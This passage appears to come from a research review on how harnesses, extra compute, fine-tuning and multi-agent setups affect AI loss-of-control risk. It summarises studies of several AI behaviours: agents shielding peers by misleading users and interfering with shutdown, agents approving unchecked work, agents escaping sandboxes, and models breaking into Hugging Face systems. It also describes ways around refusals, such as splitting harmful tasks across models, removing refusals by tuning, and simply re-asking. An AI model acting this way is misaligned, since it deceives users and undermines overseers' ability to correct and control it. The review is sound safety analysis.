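These differences between harnesses may shrink as models improve. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the survey's scores ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and part of that spread comes from the difference between the two models. Some narrowing is inevitable near the top of a scale. The share of failures eliminated by the best harness fell less sharply, from about 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 16% for the newer models. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that the choice of harness affected cost more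 than accuracy for open-weight models. However, their benchmark leaves little room for improvement, because the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the 642 tasks in a simple harness.

Whether better models gain more or less from a richer harness may depend on the kind of work. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes a ten-model comparison by Hu and colleagues in which better models gained less when repairing specific faults but more in open-ended work on a whole codebase. Open-ended work is closer to what people now ask of agents, and to the long, unsupervised activity that a severe loss of control would require.

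Some of the apparent gains from tools may also come from cheating. While preparing their benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model with internet access had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. With access to the code-sharing site GitHub blocked, only 237 of those successes remained. A benchmark designer is right to discount the other 114, but an estimate of what an agent can achieve with internet access should include them.

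### More computing for the same model

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how much better agents perform when they are allowed to work for longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, and kept the harness fixed. They raised the token limit to between ten and a thousand times the usual level, let the harness summarise earlier work, and allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt at a task. In one version they told the agent whether each submission was correct, and in another they only acknowledged receiving it.

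According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. For cybersecurity, AISI estimated a time horizon, which is the length of task a model has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled human would take. The leading models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. In AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model it tested finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

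With a low token limit, models fail the longest tasks first, because those tasks need the most tokens. A low limit also hides progress, because newer models use extra computing better than older ones. Someone who tested a model at 2.5 million tokens and then released it could have underestimated the length of task it could handle by a factor of seven, even with the same weights, tools and instructions.

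The gains vary by task, though. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. Extra computing helps most where an agent can check its work, for example by running code or trying an attack, and least where feedback is weak. The cybersecurity results may somewhat overstate the gains, because those tests notified the agent when it had succeeded. A person breaking into a real system would usually find out too, but an agent managing a company's accounts might not find out for months.

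Each equal gain in performance also costs more than the last. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing used, and found no plateau. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in tokens gives about the same improvement. If the first increase adds $9 to the cost, the second adds $90 and the third $900.

None of these results converts easily into a compute-equivalent gain. The conversion requires comparable plain models whose training compute is known, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists no training compute for most of the leading closed models.

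### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled adversary could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed the adversary would have technical expertise, good systems for reinforcement learning and millions of dollars of computing, but not the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as that adversary, training the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, with OpenAI's own methods.

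They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to answer specialist questions with a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They compared the model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

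On OpenAI's internal evaluations, the tuned model scored below o3 overall. It scored one point higher than o3 on one biology test, but lower on the other biology tests and on all the cybersecurity tests. On four external tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell short of "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

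Fine-tuning achieved less than one might expect from the 2023 figures. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. In cybersecurity, the original model had not refused the tasks, and the browser helped it make progress only 4% of the time. None of the further methods that Wallace and colleagues tried, including supervised fine-tuning and letting the model choose among several next steps, added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional-level set. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would struggle to do so undetected on someone else's live system.

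OpenAI concluded that releasing the model would add little to the risk from open-weight models that people could already download. This conclusion was cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues did not tune the competing models and so probably underestimated what an adversary could already do with them. But their harnesses were simple, and they acknowledged that more elaborate ones might have drawn out more capability. They also warned that a series of releases could each add little risk but together raise it to a dangerous level.

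A determined adversary with gpt-oss could not match the closed model o3 overall, but a year after o3's release, people could apparently download an open-weight model that was at least as capable in general. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, o3 scores 147.3, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6. However, the uncertainty ranges for o3 and Kimi K2.6 overlap, and the index does not measure biological or cyber risk specifically.

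The study measured how much the model could help a malicious person, which is misuse rather than loss of control. OpenAI tracks a third type of dangerous capability, self-improvement, which bears more directly on loss of control. Wallace and colleagues left it out because they considered the model far from the danger level and thought modest fine-tuning unlikely to change that. They also observed that the model failed at cyber tasks mostly because it managed its time badly, mishandled tools and gave up on promising approaches. These general weaknesses would also hamper an agent acting against its users' wishes, and AISI's later results suggest that newer models have fewer of them.

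### How far behind open-weight models are

Nobody can recall an open-weight model or monitor every copy, so the capabilities of the best ones matter. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January. That gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months in summer 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The leading open-weight model in those tests, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model four months older on short tasks and one nearly seven months older on long simulated attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than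 the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the successor GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind in October.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed in cybersecurity, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that it had widened slightly in general capability since October 2025. AISI also cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

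The lag of several months between the best closed models and open-weight models somewhat reassures people who expect danger only from the most capable models, because it gives defenders time to prepare. If this lag holds, by about the middle of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best closed models, tune it and run it without monitoring. AISI's tests of open-weight models met few obstacles from safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, the testers simply asked again.

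### Why cheaper use matters

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering questions from a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

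Roodman and Bye used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and they warn against reading their numbers as exact. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. The figure also describes the cheapest way to reach a score, which usually means switching to a newer and smaller model, so it does not mean that a model released in 2025 now costs a thirteenth as much to run. People who think the danger lies in new training could therefore point out that some of the fall depends on it.

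However, the same kind of price difference exists for agents. AISI compared the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which appeared five months later and which anyone can download. On cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and actual costs may differ.

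Cheaper copies can increase risk even if no copy becomes more capable. For the same money, a user can make more attempts at a difficult task or let one attempt run longer, and both raise the chance of success. People will also find more uses for agents. If the price falls 13-fold and spending stays constant, 13 times as many agents will run. If each run still has the same small chance of a serious accident, the number of accidents will also rise 13-fold. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory that chipmakers ship through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once if they used leading models. With efficient open models, the number could be in the billions, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion.

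Human supervision does not become cheaper at the same rate. Suppose an agent's run costs $100 and having a person check the result costs $20, a fifth as much. If the cost of the run falls 13-fold each year, after two years it is 59 cents, and the check, still $20, costs about 34 times as much as the run. A firm that once checked everything would then have a strong financial reason to check only a sample, or nothing.

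Low prices would also help an agent that had escaped its owner's control. The agent would have to pay for computing or steal it, and the less computing it needed, the more easily it could keep running unnoticed. Running 100 million tokens through DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19 at the developer's advertised price. Cost would therefore not be much of an obstacle, but the agent would still have to find a machine able to run the model and avoid detection there.

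### Whether evaluators already count the gains

Defenders of public models can reply that competent evaluators now test more than the bare model. AISI tests at several computing budgets, including very large ones, and OpenAI tested fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss before releasing it. Where evaluators do this, the published results already include much of the gain, and customers who add an ordinary harness should see few surprises.

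But McFadyen and colleagues observe that many evaluations still use modest token budgets and allow only one submission. The researchers deliberately used simple methods themselves, so their results are a lower bound on what the models can do. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it compared, and says it probably underestimated them slightly as a result.

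Testing different harnesses on fixed weights can also miss gains that come from changing both together. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, a trained model's success rate fell when researchers moved it to a new harness with more useful actions. An evaluator who stopped there would have rejected the new harness, but after further training with the same budget for each harness, it produced the best agent. Anyone with an open-weight model can do that training after the evaluators have finished.

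Davidson and colleagues therefore proposed a safety buffer, in which developers act at a lower level of measured capability than the one they consider dangerous. Their example was Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least 10% of the time. The right size for the buffer depends on how much future enhancements will add, which cannot yet be determined from the data. If AISI's cybersecurity results are typical of long tasks, the buffer would have to be large for any model tested on a small budget.

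The gains have already leveled off on some tasks, such as medical questions, and extra sampling did not help gpt-oss on the biology tests. But on long tasks, AISI found no plateau in its simulated attacks, and newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, more capable models also benefited more from a richer harness on open-ended work. Gains on these tasks will presumably level off at some point, but the measurements do not yet show where.

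### From greater capability to loss of control

All these experiments measure capability, meaning whether an agent can complete a task that somebody has given it. A severe loss of control also requires a propensity to act against human control and an environment that allows it. Some enhancements may make accidents less likely. For example, a harness that makes an agent test each command on a copy of the data before running it on the original might have prevented the deletion at PocketOS.

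Extra computing most improves an agent's ability to carry out long plans without help, one of the abilities that Bengio and colleagues consider necessary for a severe loss of control. An agent with a time horizon of 14 hours can also do more damage before anyone checks on it than one with a horizon of two hours, through either a mistake or a habit acquired in training. These gains weaken the argument that public models are too limited to be dangerous, but they don't show how any particular model will behave.

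These results do not show that public models are already capable enough to escape human control. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders trying to detect and expel the intruder, and breaking into a network is only one part of escaping control. The most relevant test in the 2023 review was by Kinniment and colleagues, who examined whether agents could acquire resources and set up AI models on new machines. The agents could find a password in a set of files, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet. Repeating that test on today's public models, with budgets of tens of millions of tokens, would provide better evidence about loss of control than another coding benchmark.

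## What experiments with combined models show

Developers usually test a model alone, but people often run models in groups. One agent may plan a job and assign parts of it to others, or agents from different firms may deal with each other. Testing each model alone isn't enough, because a group can be less safe than its members. The same is true of machines and software in general.

### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

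Suppose a family is planning a surprise birthday party for Maya and uses two simple assistants. One reads the family calendar, which lists the party, and copies the week's events to a shared noticeboard that Maya never looks at. The other cannot see the calendar, but it emails a daily summary of the noticeboard to the whole family, including Maya. Neither assistant reveals the party when tested alone, but when both are running, Maya gets an email about it.

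*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves, using just three capabilities, that two agents together can reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. One agent has capability A, the other has capability B, and any system with both can reach the forbidden capability, C. In the example, A is knowing about the party, B is being able to write to Maya, and C is telling her about it. A diagram that links capabilities only in pairs would not show this danger, because neither A nor B leads to C by itself.

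*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different construction, which should worry testers more. It uses two families of numbered agents, and every agent is safe alone. A pair with one agent from each family is unsafe only if their numbers match. Agent 7 could therefore pass tests with a hundred partners and fail with the next one. Nobody could test every combination, either. One public leaderboard listed over 2,000 models (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*), which makes about 2 million possible pairs and 1.3 billion groups of three.

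Software engineers have long known that patches that pass their own tests can interact badly, a problem noted in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026). But many programs work safely together, and a proof that safety *can* fail in combination doesn't show how often it does with real models.

### A capable model and a compliant one

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) ran the founding experiment on real models in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. A model can be safe because it refuses harmful requests, as leading models are trained to do, or because it isn't capable enough to carry them out, as was true of many weaker open-weight models at the time. The paper tested whether an adversary could combine the ability of the first kind of model with the second kind's compliance with harmful requests.

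The researchers split each harmful task so that the capable model worked only on parts that were harmless in themselves, while the weaker model did the rest. The capable model never received a harmful request, so nobody had to defeat its safeguards. The researchers tried this in four areas: code with a deliberate security flaw, explicit images, hacking scripts, and tweets meant to turn particular people against a politician. The table gives one pairing from each of the first three.

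| Task | Weaker model alone | Capable model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate flaw | 3% (Llama 2 70B) | 0% (Claude 3 Opus) | 43% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | 2% (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 0% (DALL-E 3) | 30% |
| Hacking scripts | 11% (Mixtral 8x7B) | 2% (Claude 3 Opus) | 22% |

Jones and colleagues first asked each model for the harmful output directly, then split the task as before but gave every part to the same model. Where both results exist, the single-model figure is the better of the two. Splitting the task helped little without a second model, so most of the gain came from combining models. In the tweet experiment, GPT-4 simulated the targets. The pair beat either model alone by 5% when the tweets had one target and by 33% when they had to work on two people at once.

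The 43% success rate comes from the pairing that improved most on the coding tasks. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, already succeeded 24% of the time by itself, and combining it with Claude 3 Opus raised this to 50%. Mixtral 8x7B improved only from 25% to 31%. The tasks were synthetic. GPT-4 graded the code and the scripts, but grading errors are unlikely to explain jumps as large as 3% to 43%.

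Success generally rose with the ability of either model, so Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow. But an adversary has no need to combine models once the compliant one can do the whole task alone, and the best open-weight models are now only months behind the leading ones. In 2025, Srivastav and Zhang also found that breaking harmful requests into harmless ones made attacks more successful, according to Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*.

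This makes it hard to settle a model's risk at release. Each new model, from any developer, can be paired with every existing one, so the risk a model adds can rise after its release even if the model itself doesn't change. Jones and colleagues concluded that developers need to keep re-evaluating a model for as long as it is deployed.

However, the experiment demonstrates misuse rather than loss of control, in which a system goes beyond what anyone intended. A person chose the goal, and a fixed plan directed the models toward it. The experiment does show that capability and willingness can be in different models, so a group might meet two of the conditions for a severe loss of control even when no member meets both. But the willingness in this experiment was willingness to obey a human.

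### Teams with no adversary

Experiments without an adversary are harder to interpret. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, warns that a failure in a group may not depend on interaction between the agents, since one of them might have failed the same way alone. A useful experiment therefore needs to compare the group with a single agent doing the same job.

Shen and colleagues, who include Erik Jones and work mostly at Anthropic, made that comparison on 12 tasks, giving the work either to one agent or to a team of agents with different roles. Ten tasks asked for business advice in situations where US regulators had accused real companies of breaking the law. One asked how a regional bank could raise its profits, a problem the lender Countrywide had dealt with through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were software projects: a news recommender whose most popular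 articles were often false, and a hospital system that had to weigh treatment costs against missed cases of sepsis.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics, which Shen and colleagues scored mainly against Anthropic's published standards for Claude. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave single agents an average of 0.72 for ethics and teams 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22% of the gap on the advice tasks.

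The transcripts suggest why this happened. When a manager agent divided up the work, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to drop any concern that their instructions did not mention. When an agent did object, the others often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In the software teams, reviewers approved work after running the existing tests, without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

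The effect depends heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics penalty for working in a team fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the advice tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the hospital task, but stayed at 0.14 for the news recommender. OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5 mini had trouble following the email format. Better training of individual models can therefore carry over to teams, though not reliably. The harm was also mild by the standards of loss-of-control risk, since a person could have read the bad proposal and rejected it.

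### How goals and attitudes spread

A group of agents could be dangerous if one misaligned agent passed its goals to others. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether this happens through persistent memory, the notes that many harnesses let an agent keep for later sessions. They used 11 models and 20 scenarios. In each run, a prompt gave the first agent a harmful disposition but put it in a situation where it could not act on that disposition. A second agent, with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, then started work with the first agent's notes.

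When the prompt stated the harmful goal outright, the second agent carried it out in 58% of runs. When the prompt described only what the first agent valued, the second agent did so in 18% of runs, and every model did so in at least one scenario. Goals could also pass from weaker models to more capable ones and persist through 100 sessions of unrelated work. Nothing spread in control runs without the harmful goal.

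Das and colleagues had to create the misalignment themselves, because current models do not generally pursue such goals, so their experiment tests what happens after a model has become misaligned. It also measured only one handover between agents. As with an infection, a goal would spread widely only if each affected agent passed it on to more than one other on average, and would otherwise die out. That average depends on how many later agents read the notes, which varies between deployments.

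Models' attitudes can also shift through conversation. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) ran more than 3,500 three-player games in which agents could cooperate or betray each other, and gave them a personality questionnaire before and after. When one opponent was instructed to win by any means, the share of Machiavellian statements that Llama 3.3 70B agreed with rose by 36 percentage points after five rounds. The share rose by 25 points for DeepSeek V3.2, barely changed for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and fell by 8 points for Qwen 2.5 72B. A questionnaire is weak evidence about what an agent would do with real permissions, but the differences between models show that the shift is not inevitable.

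A bad member does not always do much damage. *Among Us* (2026) put deliberately malicious models into systems where several models work together. Scores fell by about 7% on reasoning and 8% on safety, and outside supervisors that could exclude members recovered about 95% of the original performance.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports the result that bears most directly on loss of control. Researchers told models about their past dealings with another model, then gave them tasks in which that model might be shut down. All eight models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect the other model without being told to, for instance by misleading users or interfering with the shutdown. Models also protected themselves more when a peer was present, which testing each model alone would have missed. The highest rate in any condition was 99%, but the scenarios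 were constructed, so the tests don't measure how often such situations arise.

### Agents that check each other

Since human checking is expensive, firms have good reason to let agents check each other. Two studies from late 2026 used the same game to examine how this can go wrong. Two agents each complete a task and then accept or reject the other's work. Under the game's rule, an agent may accept only after reading the complete record of how the other did its task. But the agents' messages are too short to carry the record, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject.

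The reward favors breaking the rule. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches the truth. If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, accepting it unread earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p), so the incentive to accept grows as the agents become more competent. In the experiments reported in *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), p was about 0.87, so accepting earned about 8.7 points on average and obeying the rule about 1.3.

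Luo and colleagues ran ten sequences of ten episodes with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. At least one of the two agents rejected the work in every first episode, but by the end of each sequence both were accepting work they had not verified. Both agents accepted unverified work in 65 of the 100 episodes. After the researchers trained the model to base its verdict on whether the record had arrived, that number fell to 1. The trained agents still accepted verified work as often as before.

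In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what stops agents from accepting unverified work once they have formed the habit. Announcing that the rewards had ended made little difference with three other models, where both agents still accepted unverified work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes. When Cahyono replaced one agent while the rewards continued, the new agent often picked up the habit. Erasing both agents' memories ended the habit, as did letting the agents send the full record. With the full record, they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

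"Collusion" is a strong word for this, because the agents had a rule they could not satisfy and a reward for ignoring it. Still, no one intended the result, and a supervisor who saw only the approvals would have thought the checks were working. Oversight could realistically weaken over time in this way. Both studies also found a fix, which suggests that reconfiguring a system can restore a safeguard as well as remove one.

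Evidence that agents collude without such an incentive is thinner. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two agents in a cooperative team a private channel and no instruction to misuse it. For 11 of 19 models, the pair did better relative to its teammates than in a team without the channel. But if the channel made no difference, chance would produce 11 or more such results about a third of the time. Only two models showed clear signs of collusion in their messages, and the team's work suffered little. The design also cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another way to talk.

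### One deviation among a thousand agents

Even if interaction does no harm, numbers matter. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of a serious deviation over some period, and the agents are independent. The chance that at least one of 1,000 agents deviates is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

For 100 agents it is about 10%, and for 10,000 it is nearly certain.

However, agents that share weights are unlikely to fail independently. The next table keeps each agent's average risk at 0.1% and changes only how the failures are related. In the middle row, there is a 1% chance of an unusual event, such as a confusing software update that reaches every agent. If it happens, each agent has a 10% chance of deviating.

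| How 1,000 agents fail | Chance of at least one deviation | Chance of 50 or more at once |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | Practically zero |
| After a shared event | About 1% | About 1% |
| All together | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The expected number of deviations is the same in every row (one), but correlation makes incidents rarer and much larger. Staff can usually deal with one misbehaving agent, but 50 or 1,000 at once might overwhelm them, so the correlated cases are more worrying for loss of control.

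Correlation also weakens automated checking. A second agent that catches 95% of deviations would reduce the 63% to about 5%, but one that has many of the same blind spots and catches half would reduce it only to 39%.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because their mistakes are often similar. Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since any sensible forecaster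 is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Neither study measured harmful behaviour, which may be more or less correlated than these errors.

One advantage of shared flaws is that testers need to find each one only once, and the developer of a hosted model can then correct it in every copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing across deployments that share models or tools, and testing groups of agents even when each agent has already been judged safe.

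### Whether a group can outgrow its members

A group of agents might also become more capable than any of its members. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts the failures of such groups into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It lists "emergent agency" among the factors that raise the risk. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, describes emergent agency as new capabilities or goals that arise at the group level.

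*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. In the paper's example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the calculations, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary.

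Agents may coordinate better than people. They can exchange information very quickly, and one coordinator can deal directly with every member, without layers of management. Copies of the same model may have fewer conflicting aims. Tomašev and colleagues think groups also make economic sense, because a cheap specialist is good enough for most jobs. Better software for distributing tasks could suddenly make groups more capable. A dangerous capability could then appear without a new training run, and evaluators might miss it because they test individual models rather than networks.

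However, the network they describe is a possible future one, and they say it will stay sparse as long as connecting agents is expensive and awkward.

Coordination also has a more basic drawback, since every handover between agents can lose information or introduce a mistake. If each of 100 handovers succeeds 99% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 37% of the time. Other agents may then treat a mistake as established fact. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) calls this false consensus when the error's influence on the group stays above a set threshold for several rounds.

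The best measurements of these drawbacks come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google and MIT. It compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same tools and amount of computing. Teams did up to 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and up to 70% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before. Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task set. Teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about 4-fold for teams with a coordinator that checked the work.

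This is good evidence against the idea that more agents always means more capability. It is especially relevant to a severe loss of control, which would probably require long plans with many dependent steps. Every kind of team did worse than one agent on tasks like that. But parts of such a plan, such as searching for a weakness, can run in parallel, and in July 2026 agents in an OpenAI test pooled their work without any human directing them to. The study also kept budgets equal, so it did not test adding agents without taking computing away from the rest, which someone running cheap open-weight agents can do.

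Coordination failures don't make a system safe. In *Worse Together* (2026), giving each user a separate agent created coordination problems and led to worse results for the group, even though the agents were meant to help. Agents that interfere with each other are less likely to carry out a long plan against their operators, but more likely to cause accidental damage.

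## How a model's behaviour changes with its instructions and safeguards

An agent that can break into a server may still leave it alone, so its propensity to do harm matters as well as its capability. Testers can observe that propensity only in a particular configuration, because the weights do nothing until someone runs them. The more propensity depends on the configuration rather than the weights, the less a developer can expect a measurement made before release to hold once a customer rewrites the instructions or switches off a filter.

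Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which arises only in some circumstances. The company considers it very unlikely that it has missed severe pervasive misalignment in its models. For context-dependent misalignment, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

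Configuration can change what an agent tries to do, or only what it succeeds in doing. A system prompt, the instructions that a harness places ahead of the user's request, mainly affects what the agent tries. A filter or approval step may block an attempt without making the agent less likely to try. Stix and colleagues' definition of propensity covers both effects, but the difference matters if someone removes the filter, because the agent may still try as often as it did before the filter was added.

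Instructions are part of a model's configuration, but how far they can change its behaviour also depends on the weights produced by training. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models. It more often followed system prompts that asked it to assert claims it knew to be false.

### A hundredfold difference

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test that used a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI then built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while it works on those exercises. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt.

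The original test also lacked other protections that OpenAI gives its customers, such as safety classifiers and an automatic reviewer of agents' actions. OpenAI later ran the reviewer on some of the recorded runs, and it flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. These estimates may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

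The 100-fold result is fair evidence for the view that public models add little risk. Customers use ChatGPT with its harness and system prompt, so a test without them greatly overstates how often the product would do the same thing. Anthropic makes a similar argument about incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. It thinks that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and that its production safeguards would have added a defence the tests lacked.

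But the same result supports the other side, because the protection came from parts that another configuration may not have. A firm that builds its own agent on a hosted model can write its own system prompt and harness. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets neither ChatGPT's harness nor OpenAI's monitoring. Even a few such users could matter. Suppose that 99% of runs use the production setup and 1% use a bare one with 100 times the rate of incidents. If the production rate is r, the average rate is

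0.99 × r + 0.01 × 100r = 1.99r

The 1% of runs would therefore cause about half of all the incidents.

It is hard to know how much to conclude from the 100-fold figure. OpenAI's announcement does not name the model or give the rates before and after. A fall from 50% to 0.5% would still leave a serious problem, while a fall from 0.1% to 0.001% might not. The announcement's use of "can" also suggests that the reduction was smaller in some comparisons. OpenAI changed the harness and the system prompt together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. The prompt might have made the agent more cautious, or the harness might have given it less opportunity to do damage. If the harness caused most of the reduction, the agent's inclinations may have changed much less than 100-fold.

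The same investigation found evidence that the weights affect behaviour. During a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the break-in, agents increasingly probed systems they should not have probed and communicated with each other without permission. OpenAI believes that training rewarded some of this behaviour and may have made it more likely later. Settings also affected behaviour, as some agents turned to riskier strategies when they used more reasoning effort. The extra computing that makes a model more capable may therefore also make it behave worse, at least on tasks it cannot solve honestly.

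Some companies sell the same weights in more than one configuration. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic evidently thinks the safeguards make enough difference to base access on them. However, it designed them to prevent misuse, and they won't necessarily stop an agent from overstepping its permissions in ordinary work.

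### Older models that behave worse

Agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. Anthropic tested its models in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5.

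An older model can therefore behave much worse than a newer one. This counts against the view that precautions belong with new training runs, because in this case the newer training seems to have removed most of the bad behaviour. Anyone still running the older model would have the problem, and some firms will have good reasons not to switch, such as having already tested their software with it.

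Newer models are not always better behaved, as Mythos 5.1's dishonesty under pressure shows. They are also more capable, so a single lapse may do more harm. If a new model misbehaved a twelfth as often as an old one but caused 20 times as much damage each time, its expected damage per run would be higher, even though its record would look far better.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation of this kind in more detail. Siren gives a model a routine task in a weakened sandbox and puts something outside the sandbox that would help it finish. A model can reach outside without misusing what it finds, so the evaluation considers reaching outside and misuse separately. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models.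 This probably explains how a model could use outside credentials or files about 3% of the time and still reach outside quite often.

In Siren, O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tested simple changes that a business could make when it deploys an agent. For example, they described the sandbox and its rules to the model and gave it a way to report weaknesses. Such measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A reduction that large would take a model from reaching outside in a third of cases to doing so in just over 1%. The changes required no new training, and some were little more than clear instructions, so an agent may sometimes overstep a boundary because nobody has told it where the boundary is.

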